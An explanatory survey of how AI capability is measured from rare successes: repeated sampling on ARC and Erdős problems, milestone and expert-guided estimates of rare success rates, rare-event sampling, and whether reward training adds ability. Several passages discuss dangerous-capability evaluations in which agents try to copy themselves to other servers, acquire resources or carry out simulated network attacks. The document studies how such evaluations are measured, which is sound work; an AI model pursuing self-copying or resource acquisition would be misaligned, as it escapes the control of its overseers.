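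In 2019, Chollet suggested that neural networks could solve ARC by guiding a search through possible programs, because there are far too many to try them all (*ARC Prize 2024*, 2024). Greenblatt's system did roughly that, but ARC Prize did not accept the result as evidence that GPT-4o could reason about new puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* argues that models like GPT-4o know plenty of reusable functions but can't recombine them into a new program for a new task. On this view, the sampling and testing around GPT-4o made up for what the model couldn't do. The post says that OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 can recombine functions this way itself. It suggests that o3 searches through possible solutions in words as it writes, but notes that this account of how o3 works is speculation.

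ARC Prize also objects to the number of attempts. In its post on o1, it says that people consider only a handful of possible solutions to a puzzle, and that finding the answer only after a hundred guesses is not a sign of intelligence.

This is a good argument against equating the system with a person who solves the puzzle right away, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o contributed no reasoning. Testing can only reject programs, so GPT-4o still had to write one that worked, usually by combining several operations in a way that suited the puzzle. A low success rate can also have causes other than poor reasoning. A person who often misread the colours in a grid would need many attempts even if they found the rule easily. The dispute is therefore partly about how much GPT-4o and the selection each contributed.

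### Selection measured in bits

Choosing one item from N supplies at most log₂(N) bits of information, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Picking one of 8,000 programs therefore supplies at most about 13 bits. Each doubling of the number of programs raises this limit by one bit, and on Greenblatt's figures it raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

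A whole number from 0 to 999 contains about 10 bits of information. Drawing 10,000 samples for a MATH problem with such an answer, then using the answer key to pick the right one, can supply up to 13.3 bits. That is enough to determine the answer, which is why the guesser does so well.

An ARC answer contains far more information than the 13 bits from selection. Specifying a grid of 10 by 10 squares in ten possible colours takes 332 bits if nothing is known about it beforehand. Much of the difference comes from the puzzle, because the answer often repeats parts of the grid the solver starts with. The remainder has to come from GPT-4o and the prompt.

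In Greenblatt's system, the 13 bits came from the example pairs, which are part of the puzzle and available to any solver. Only the allowance of three answers used the hidden solution, and it supplied at most 1.6 bits. In the coverage figures for MATH, however, all the selection relied on an answer key that a real user wouldn't have. Both systems choose only a few times per problem, whereas a person who chooses every step the model takes can add information each time.

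Comparing GPT-4o's programs with random typing would overstate the model's contribution. Typing 300 characters at random on a 95-character keyboard has about one chance in 10^593 of producing a given Python program, which makes needing only 8,000 attempts look impressive. But countless different programs would solve the same puzzle, and a model that had learned only Python's grammar would also beat random typing by an enormous margin.

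Systematic search is a tougher baseline. ARC Prize estimated that beating ARC by brute force would take over 100 million programs per puzzle, or 26.6 bits of selection. Greenblatt used about 1/12,500 as many, so on this comparison GPT-4o and its prompt reduced the selection needed by nearly 14 bits. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the estimate is for beating the benchmark, while Greenblatt solved half of a sample. The same ARC Prize post also says that brute force can solve at least 50% of ARC without any AI.

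Brute-force systems combine operations from a small language that people designed in advance, so the choice of operations reflects human knowledge of what is likely to be useful. Greenblatt put human knowledge into his prompt instead. Generating a program with GPT-4o also takes far more computing power than one step of a systematic search. *ARC Prize 2024* reported that program searches guided by language models and brute-force searches both scored in the 40% range with comparable amounts of computing. GPT-4o's guidance greatly reduced the number of programs tried, but there is no clear evidence that it reduced total computing.

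Neither baseline separates reasoning from familiarity with the puzzles. The public puzzles had been online for years when Greenblatt ran his test, so GPT-4o's training data may have included some of them, or discussions of their solutions.

### From sampled to dependable success on ARC

If a model succeeds once in thousands of attempts, later models may succeed nearly every time. This happened on the first version of ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. In 2026, ARC Prize verified scores of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's attempts cost $0.52 per puzzle, which is too little for it to have written thousands of long programs for each one.

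*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) found that, with one attempt to write a working program, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 20.75% of ARC test puzzles and GPT-4.1 solved 8%. With about 6,000 samples and revisions per puzzle, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more than GPT-4.1 did in one attempt, and models with over 32 billion solved more than Claude did. The paper adds that the gains from search usually grow only with the logarithm of the computing budget, and that the quality of the underlying model ultimately limits them.

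Search also became more efficient. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists one system that reached 77.1% at an estimated $2.56 per puzzle by evolving programs over several rounds, and another that reached 79.6% by having Grok 4 evolve plain-English instructions. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call repeatedly improving a solution to each puzzle in this way the defining theme of 2025.

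Models solved ARC puzzles through repeated sampling before they could solve them dependably, but GPT-4o's rare correct programs may not have been the reason to expect that dependability. Newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and may try and reject several rules along the way. Part of the search that Greenblatt ran outside the model could now take place inside a single answer, so a single attempt in 2026 is not equivalent to a single program in 2024. Moving the search inside the answer would still be an advance, because the model has to identify the failed ideas itself.

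Developers have also had years to train on similar puzzles. Mitchell describes how the team MindsAI automatically generated many variations on the 400 training puzzles and trained a language model on them. Before answering each new puzzle, the team trained the model further on variations of that puzzle. This method led the contest in 2024 with 43% on the private set. The 2026 list also includes a network with only 7 million parameters that scores 45%. That is far too small for a general language model, so a score close to Greenblatt's doesn't require general reasoning.

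Results on new puzzles help separate the two explanations. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, has rules that earlier training could not have covered so directly. The systems that scored 77.1% and 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 scored 26.0% and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, respectively, though later models have narrowed this gap. Scores of almost 80% on ARC-AGI-1 were therefore a poor guide to how those systems would do on harder, unfamiliar puzzles. Because ARC-AGI-2 is harder as well as newer, the drop can't show how much of the earlier success came from familiarity.

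### Open Erdős problems

Unsolved mathematical problems reduce the worry that a model has memorized the solution, since no complete solution exists. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) presented 68 such problems from the many hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones that would be worth a paper in a leading journal if a person solved them. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, and guessing whether a statement is true doesn't help because the checker accepts only a complete proof.

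The test also addresses a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), that "[s]uccesses are announced and failures are not." If a company reports one solved problem without saying how many it tried, readers can't tell whether the success came from a capable model or a very large search. In Epoch AI's test, each model had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

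An attempt here is very different from one of Brown and colleagues' samples, because the agent could work for many hours, consult an offline collection of mathematics papers, run calculations and repair a proof that Lean had rejected. Astra disproved a third statement in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because the solution went over budget. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch AI enforced the limit using another model's prices. At the real prices, the solution cost $405.

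They then made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent settings, and across all attempts Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

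Astra solved problems 74 and 126 dependably, at least under these conditions. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the successes on each problem included three distinct arguments, so Astra wasn't repeating one lucky idea. Its results on problems 548 and 571 are closer to success by repeated sampling, although one success in three attempts is a far higher rate than Gemma-2B's on programming problems.

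On 56 of the other problems, Astra made 172 attempts and never succeeded. If all 56 had the same chance of success, 172 failures would imply a chance below about 2% per attempt. But the chance probably varies between problems, and Astra attempted most of them only two to five times. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Adamczewski and Bloom take the extra solutions as a sign that spending more produces more solutions. However, the later attempts differed in budget and agent settings as well as number, so we can't tell from the results which of these helped. The researchers describe the later attempts as unsystematic and keep Astra's official score at 3%.

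Many of the unsolved problems may not have been far out of reach. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. These solutions confirm that AI systems can solve more of the problems than Astra did in Epoch AI's attempts, but a list of solved problems can't show how often a system would succeed on the next one, because it leaves out the number of attempts and the failures.

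## A person choosing the model's next action: DeepMind's estimate of rare success

When a model fails every attempt at a task, its chance of success may be zero or just too small to detect in that many attempts. Suppose an agent completes a long task once in a million runs. After 10,000 failures, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 0.03%, which is 300 times the true rate. The evaluator would need a million runs on average to see one success.

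Evaluators may still need an estimate of a rare success rate if the task is dangerous, such as an agent copying itself to another server. Rare successes can also become much more common after a modest improvement. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes the task about once in a million runs. At 80% per step, it succeeds in 1.2% of runs, and at 90%, it succeeds in 12%.

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate such rates in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), using tasks easy enough that they could measure the true success rate directly.

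### Multiplying the success rates of the parts

The milestone method divides a task into parts that the agent must complete in a fixed order. Evaluators measure how often the agent completes the first part, how often it completes the second once the first is done, and so on. They then multiply these rates, as in the formula for a chain of steps.

If a task has six parts and the agent completes each one 10% of the time, its overall success rate is one in a million. An estimate based on 100 runs of each part, or 600 short runs in all, would be within about a factor of two of the true rate roughly two-thirds of the time. It would take over a million full runs to get the same precision.

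Each run has to start with the earlier parts already done. Phuong and colleagues used a solution written by a person, while Højmark and colleagues picked at random from the agent's own successful runs on the earlier parts. A human solution may make the later parts look easier than they are, because it contains none of the agent's mistakes. In the running-sum experiment, such mistakes made further errors more likely.

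Meyerson and colleagues used a similar method to predict how their Towers of Hanoi system would perform over a million moves. They tested a random sample of moves, assuming each time that all the earlier moves had been right. The assumption was safe because each call to the model started with a clean context.

### Paying for an expert's help

The milestone method gives an estimate of zero if the agent never completes one of the parts. For such tasks, Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N. At each step, the model writes N possible actions, and software ranks them by the probability the model assigned to each. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress, and the agent carries it out.

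The method charges for this help in bits of information. Picking item i on the list costs

log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

so the first item costs 1 bit, the second 2.6 and the sixteenth 8.1. The estimated chance of success without help is 2 to the power of minus the total cost. This is the same as multiplying 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the steps.

In information theory, naming an item with probability p takes −log₂(p) bits. The method therefore assumes that the first item is the one needed half the time, the second a sixth of the time and the third a twelfth. These probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list, but they are the same at every step of every task, whatever actions the model has written.

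### A charge for choices that hardly matter

Suppose the expert picks the first action at every step of a ten-step task. The method counts 10 bits in total and estimates a success rate of 1 in 1,024. But if 95% of the model's possible actions at each step were acceptable, the model would complete the task alone 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the time, and the estimate would be about 600 times too low. Rejecting the bad 5% of actions supplies only 0.07 bits per step, while the method counts at least 1.

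Højmark and colleagues argue that no other conversion from bits to probability would work either. Their example is an agent that has to print "hello world" after fixing a bug. The extra step adds at least one bit but hardly changes the chance of success. With enough such steps, an easy task takes as many bits as a hard one, so no formula based on the total can give the right probability for both.

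The expert makes successful runs more common, so the estimate has to correct for this. In theory, the right weight for an action is its probability under the model alone divided by its probability with the expert's guidance. If the expert chooses at random among the acceptable actions, the weight is the share of the model's actions that are acceptable. An expert could estimate that share by judging all the actions on the list instead of stopping at the first good one. If 15 out of 16 were acceptable at each of ten steps, the estimate would be (15/16)^10, or 52%.

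The original formula is more accurate when acceptable actions are rare. If 10% of actions are acceptable and the list is in random order, the method's factor for one step averages about 8%. But more than half of that average comes from the few cases where the first item is acceptable. The median choice is the seventh item, which gives a factor of 1.8%. An expert who guides a few runs will therefore usually get an estimate that is too low, and the shortfall multiplies with every step.

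A guided success also doesn't show that the model could have planned the task. The model can write each action it needed, but the plan may be the expert's. With 16 possible actions at each of ten steps, the expert can choose among about 10^12 paths and supply up to 40 bits of information, compared with about 13 for picking one of 8,000 finished ARC programs.

### The test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o as the agent. Four of the ten tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and the others included debugging a script and following clues through a series of folders. Each task had two to eight milestones. The researchers ran the agent 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each milestone. For the expert estimates, they guided three runs per task, with 16 possible actions at each step.

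| Task | Runs with the right final answer | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Debugging program | 40% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
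| Food sales | 95% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Double then double | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

The expert estimates were too low on every task, and their correlation with the actual success rates was only about 0.2. The estimates would have been even lower if the researchers had counted failed guided runs as zero instead of leaving them out. In the task "double then double", the agent submits the number 1 and then keeps doubling it. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight first choices in a row would give.

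The expert estimate had its smallest relative error on the hardest task, where it was also closer to the actual success rate than the milestone estimate. This fits the calculation for rare acceptable actions, but it comes from a single task with at most three guided runs. The model still succeeded on that task 3 times in 100, so the test doesn't show how large the errors would be at a success rate of one in a million.

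### Routes that miss a milestone

On seven of the ten tasks, the actual success rate was above the upper limit of the milestone estimate's confidence interval. For the Collatz and marathon tasks, the gap was less than two percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 100 runs. But on the scavenger hunt, the estimate was half the actual rate.

These figures count a run as successful if its final answer was right. Højmark and colleagues also scored the runs by a stricter rule that required every intermediate answer to be correct and in order. By that rule, the estimate was clearly wrong for only one task. The multiplication therefore works, but it leaves out runs that reach the right final answer without passing every milestone. In the freon task, these made up a third of all runs, since the agent got the final answer right in 91% of runs and met the stricter rule in 58%.

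Suppose half of an agent's runs follow the expected route and succeed 40% of the time, while the other half skip a milestone and succeed 60% of the time. The agent's true success rate is 50%, but the milestone method gives an estimate of 20%. Højmark and colleagues expect this bias to grow as tasks become more complex. In a large program, for example, an agent may fix the faults in many orders. Expert guidance can also exclude successful routes, because an expert who rejects every action that looks wrong removes the runs in which the agent would have recovered.

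### Methods from rare-event statistics

Højmark and colleagues recommend looking to rare-event sampling, a field engineers and physicists developed for problems such as estimating how often a structure fails. One of its standard tools, importance sampling, draws outputs from an altered model that produces the event more often, then weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a successful output has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the altered one, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a success.

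Several groups have since applied this to language models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often models give harmful answers, and matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained the altered model to produce the event while limiting how far it drifted from the original. They tested over 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting easiest to verify, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, even with training included.

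They did not test agents on long tasks, where importance sampling is harder. The weight of an output is a product over all its tokens, so small differences between the two models multiply, as they did in Razied's comparison of model-written and human text. A few samples with very large weights can then determine the estimate. If the altered model rarely takes one of the routes to success, the estimate will usually be too low, much as with milestones.

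Højmark and colleagues also suggested weighted ensemble sampling, which doesn't require altering the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method from physics. Suppose a model has started 100 outputs, each with a weight of 1%, and two look promising. Software copies those two at random until there are 50, which share their combined weight of 2%, or 0.04% each. It also reduces the other 98 to 50, with a weight of 1.96% each. The original model then continues all 100. If five of the promising copies produce the event and no other output does, the estimated probability is 0.2%.

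If one of the other 50 outputs produces the event, it adds its full weight to the estimate, even if it didn't look promising early on. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the software groups the outputs, although poor grouping makes it noisier. They used the model's internal representations to judge which outputs were promising, and report that the method was more efficient than plain sampling on several safety-related tasks. To use it on agents, evaluators would also have to copy the files and software that each agent was working on, which is practical in a simulated computer but usually not when the agent uses outside services.

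In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) describe research on these methods as "still in its infancy". They repeatedly cut off and rewrote the ends of stories by an 8-million-parameter model, favouring versions with more extreme scores on measures such as reading difficulty. When Yang, Mittal and colleagues tried this approach on events with known probabilities, it found none rarer than about one in 100,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead concerns how often random inputs make a given token the model's most likely next one, which doesn't show how often an agent would succeed at a fixed task.

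### What evaluators report now

Google used both of the 2024 methods in *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), its report on a family of openly available models. The report compared three models on ten tasks that tested whether they could copy themselves to other machines and acquire resources. None completed any of the tasks alone. Gemma 2 27B passed 22 of 45 milestones and needed 12,462 bits of expert help, while Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 25 and needed 11,046.

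The report did not convert the bits into probabilities. By the original formula, Gemma 2 would have about a 10^−3751 chance of completing all the tasks, which no experiment could check. The bits are more useful for roughly comparing how much help two models need, but even then every extra step, however easy, adds bits to a model's total.

No later published use of the expert method has been found. In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), testers attempted each cybersecurity challenge 10 to 200 times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges but none of 13 newer ones that required a complete attack. This approach can't measure the rare successes that the 2024 methods were meant to estimate, because even 200 failures at one challenge rule out only success rates above about 1.5%, and 10 failures rule out only rates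 above 26%.

Other evaluators give partial credit for the parts of a task instead of multiplying the parts' success rates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, with a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. With larger budgets, AISI later reported averages of 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Claude Mythos Preview. These averages show progress long before any model finishes the task, but they don't determine a model's chance of finishing. An average of 22 could mean that every run stops after step 22, or that 69% of runs complete all 32 steps and the rest fail at the first.

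## Does training on rewards add ability or only make success more frequent?

Developers can make a rare success common by training the model on it. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and is trained to give right answers more often. RLVR clearly raises the share of problems that models solve on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets models solve problems that the base model, which has only learned to predict text, would not solve in any realistic number of attempts.

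### How rewards change a model

In the standard algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes a group of answers to each problem. A verifier gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Software then calculates the answer's advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. Every token in a right answer gets the same credit, including those in any mistaken steps.

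If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, however many tokens it generated. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a zero-advantage group in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

### Why training needs a first success

Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each step right 70% of the time. It then gets the whole solution right about once in 56 million attempts. If training samples attempts in groups of eight, only about one group in 7 million would contain a right answer, so in practice the model gets no reward.

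Much easier problems also produce many groups with no right answer. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that this happens to a group of eight answers 43% of the time if the model's success rate is 10%, and 92% of the time if it is 1%.

One remedy is to reward partial progress. If a verifier can check the work after ten steps, the same model passes that first check 2.8% of the time, and about one group in five contains a run that passes. But the verifier then has to judge unfinished work, and, like the milestones evaluators use, it may give no credit to a run that takes a different route.

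Another remedy is to start with easier tasks. The model would already solve ten-step problems 2.8% of the time. If practice on them raised its accuracy to 90% per step, it would solve the 50-step problem once in 194 attempts. A better base model that started at 90% could skip the easier tasks. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) proved in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that, for a simplified class of language models, any method that explores by sampling from a base model needs more computing time the less probability that model gives to good answers.

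Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compare reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without human games. A language model could hardly learn from scratch in this way, because random text would almost never earn a reward. Its earlier training on text lets it write some answers that do, but also keeps its samples close to what it would already write, so RLVR seldom finds a new approach.

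### Base models overtake trained ones

Yue and colleagues tested whether RLVR adds ability by comparing models before and after it, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six problem sets ranging from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. They also tested programming and questions about images, using starting models that had already received some instruction tuning.

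The models trained on rewards solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model outscored its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

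| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the gain in the success rate at one attempt and barely lowered the rate at 256 attempts. Over the next 300 steps, the rate rose 3 points at one attempt and fell 4 points at 256. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems, the trained model was still a point ahead of the base model at 256 attempts after 150 steps, and fell behind only later in training.

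The trained models also solved few problems that the base models could not. On the 2024 AIME, a Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original model solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". They argue that RLVR increases the frequency of right answers the model could already produce, and narrows the range of problems it can solve. They limit this claim to current methods and suggest that better exploration, or training in which a model acts repeatedly and sees the results, might do more. They also found that distillation, where a model trains on answers written by a stronger model, improved results at every number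 of attempts.

Part of their evidence is weaker than the rest. To show that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model, they measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model, and found them at least as predictable as the base model's own. But they did this for only two AIME problems, and an answer can be predictable at most tokens and still contain a decision that the base model would rarely make.

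A loss of variety explains some of the decline at many attempts. Training on rewards lowers the entropy of a model's output, much as other kinds of further training lower its branching factor. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained models' temperature until their entropy matched the base models', the trained models did slightly better at many attempts but still fell short of the base models. Higher temperature adds randomness everywhere, but it can't bring back a particular solution whose probability has dropped to almost zero.

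### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k counts right answers reached through bad reasoning. This matters most with many attempts, because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000 and repeated guessing can easily land on the right one. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the "chain of thought") are correct.

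One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on rewards, and used a smaller reasoning model to judge each chain of thought several times. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one, as usual. By a stricter measure that also requires a correct chain of thought, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended.

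A short calculation explains how a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, p the share of answers with sound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantage of an answer with sound reasoning is

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ

which is positive whenever α is greater than β. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and p = 0.2, it is about 1.5, while flawed reasoning averages about −0.4. Sound reasoning should therefore become more common even though the verifier never reads it. But the derivation assumes that each group contains some right answers, so it doesn't explain how a model could learn to solve a problem it always fails. The effect can also be slow. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model came to answer nearly all the easier training problems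 correctly, but many of its answers still contained flawed reasoning.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that correct answers might be lucky guesses, so they read some of the reasoning themselves. Among the AIME problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model solved less than 5% of the time, they found at least one sound solution for five of the six they could judge. They also removed 12 of the 30 problems as too easy to guess, and the base models still caught up with the reward-trained ones. The base models caught up on programming problems too, where guessing is a poor explanation for success.

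The two groups examined different models, and neither check is decisive. Six problems are few, and a judge model can mistake terse or untidy reasoning for wrong reasoning, which would count against base models in particular. Wen and colleagues also found little difference between the two models on easier sets such as MATH500, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Their results make it likely that pass@k overstates what base models can do on the AIME, but this doesn't explain every case in which a base model caught up.

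### When a rare success counts as an ability

Even if the reasoning is sound, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone with no reliable way to check its answers. On this view, a base model's high score at 1,024 attempts doesn't measure anything a user would call an ability, and training should mainly turn such rare successes into a success rate of 50%.

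*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. This makes the required success rate explicit. In the paper's example, model A solves every problem half the time, while model B solves half the problems every time and never solves the rest.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
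| Pass@8 | 99.6% | 50% |
| Pass^8 | 0.4% | 50% |
| Cover@0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| Cover@0.8 | 0% | 50% |

Models A and B look the same when scored on a single attempt. With eight attempts, model A almost always succeeds if one success is enough, but almost never if all eight must succeed. Cover@τ shows that this is because model A solves many problems unreliably, while model B solves fewer problems reliably.

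Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

With one attempt, every threshold τ has the same weight. With 256 attempts, 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1.2%. Pass@256 therefore measures almost entirely whether a model's success rate is at least slightly above zero, and raising that rate from 5% to 95% hardly changes the score.

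Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of computer-generated math problems and tested it on versions unlike those in the training set. In the table, KL-Cov is a variant of GRPO designed to preserve variety.

| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

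Before training, the model solved hardly any problems dependably. Training also raised the share of problems it solved at least one time in five, so the gains were not limited to problems it had nearly mastered. On one type of problem, the untrained model was ahead only when the required success rate was below about 1%, and its score had already dropped sharply when the required rate reached 2.5%.

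No value of τ marks where ability begins, because different uses require different success rates. Even one success in a thousand attempts gives later training something to reinforce. Yue and colleagues chose pass@k to find out what a model could possibly solve rather than how useful it is.

Task length makes the distinction even less clear. Suppose training on short tasks raised a model's accuracy from 70% to 90% per step. On those tasks, the training would only have made existing successes more frequent. But on a 50-step task, pass@256 would rise from about 0.0005% to 73%, and anyone who tested the model before and after would conclude that it had gained a new ability.

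### Longer training, forgetting and lost solutions

Some researchers think the experiments that found no new abilities were too short and too narrow. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) suggested that earlier studies had kept to a single subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the models had explored enough. The objection is reasonable because a solution with a one-in-10,000 chance rarely turns up in a short run but will appear many times in a long one, and each appearance makes the next more likely. Wen and colleagues report that *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

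In the longest run in the table from Yue and colleagues, pass@256 fell steadily. Between steps 150 and 450, success at one attempt rose from 26% to 43% on the 2,000 training problems but only from 25% to 28% on new ones. The later steps mostly fitted the model to problems it had already practised, so the run is weak evidence about whether longer training on a wider range of tasks would add ability.

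Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then trained it further with GRPO. GRPO on the common digits reduced pass@k. GRPO on the rare digits raised pass@k at first and then lowered it, because the network began to forget the common ones. A network that started from random weights showed no such decline.

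They found a similar trade-off in language models. Training on a mixture of problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems did the most to extend what the model could solve, but long training on them made it worse at easy problems. In a familiar subject such as school mathematics, this forgetting can cancel out the gains, but in an unfamiliar one the model has little to forget, so the same training can raise pass@k. This would explain why *ProRL* found gains on less familiar tasks while Yue and colleagues found losses in mathematics.

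Zhou traces the losses to problems that the base model solves less than 10% of the time but would often solve in 256 attempts. In theory, training on rewards should help with these too. If it could use the exact expected reward, a solution with probability w would rise to

we^β / (we^β + 1 − w)

where β sets how strongly the training favours reward. With β = 5, a solution with a 1% chance would reach 60%. Real training uses small groups, most of which contain no right answer to such a problem. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same network and make its output less varied. The rare solution can become too unlikely to sample before the training has reinforced it.

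To prevent this, Zhou's method samples eight answers to each problem from the unchanged base model. If at least one is right, training goes ahead as usual. If none is right, training ignores the reward for that problem and instead penalizes the model for moving away from the base model's answers. In three training runs, this gave better results than ordinary GRPO, both at one attempt and at many. The method protects rare solutions but doesn't make them more frequent, and it can't supply solutions that the base model lacks.

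Cai and colleagues trained five models in three rounds. In each round, they used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, and then applied GRPO to problems in a suitable range of difficulty. On average, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. A few dozen worked solutions are much less than full distillation, but they are still outside help, so the result doesn't establish that rewards alone would have extended what the models could solve.

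### Better answers without any training

If training on rewards only makes a model's existing good answers more frequent, a different way of sampling might do the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually 4, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes likely answers much more likely and requires no verifier or answer key.

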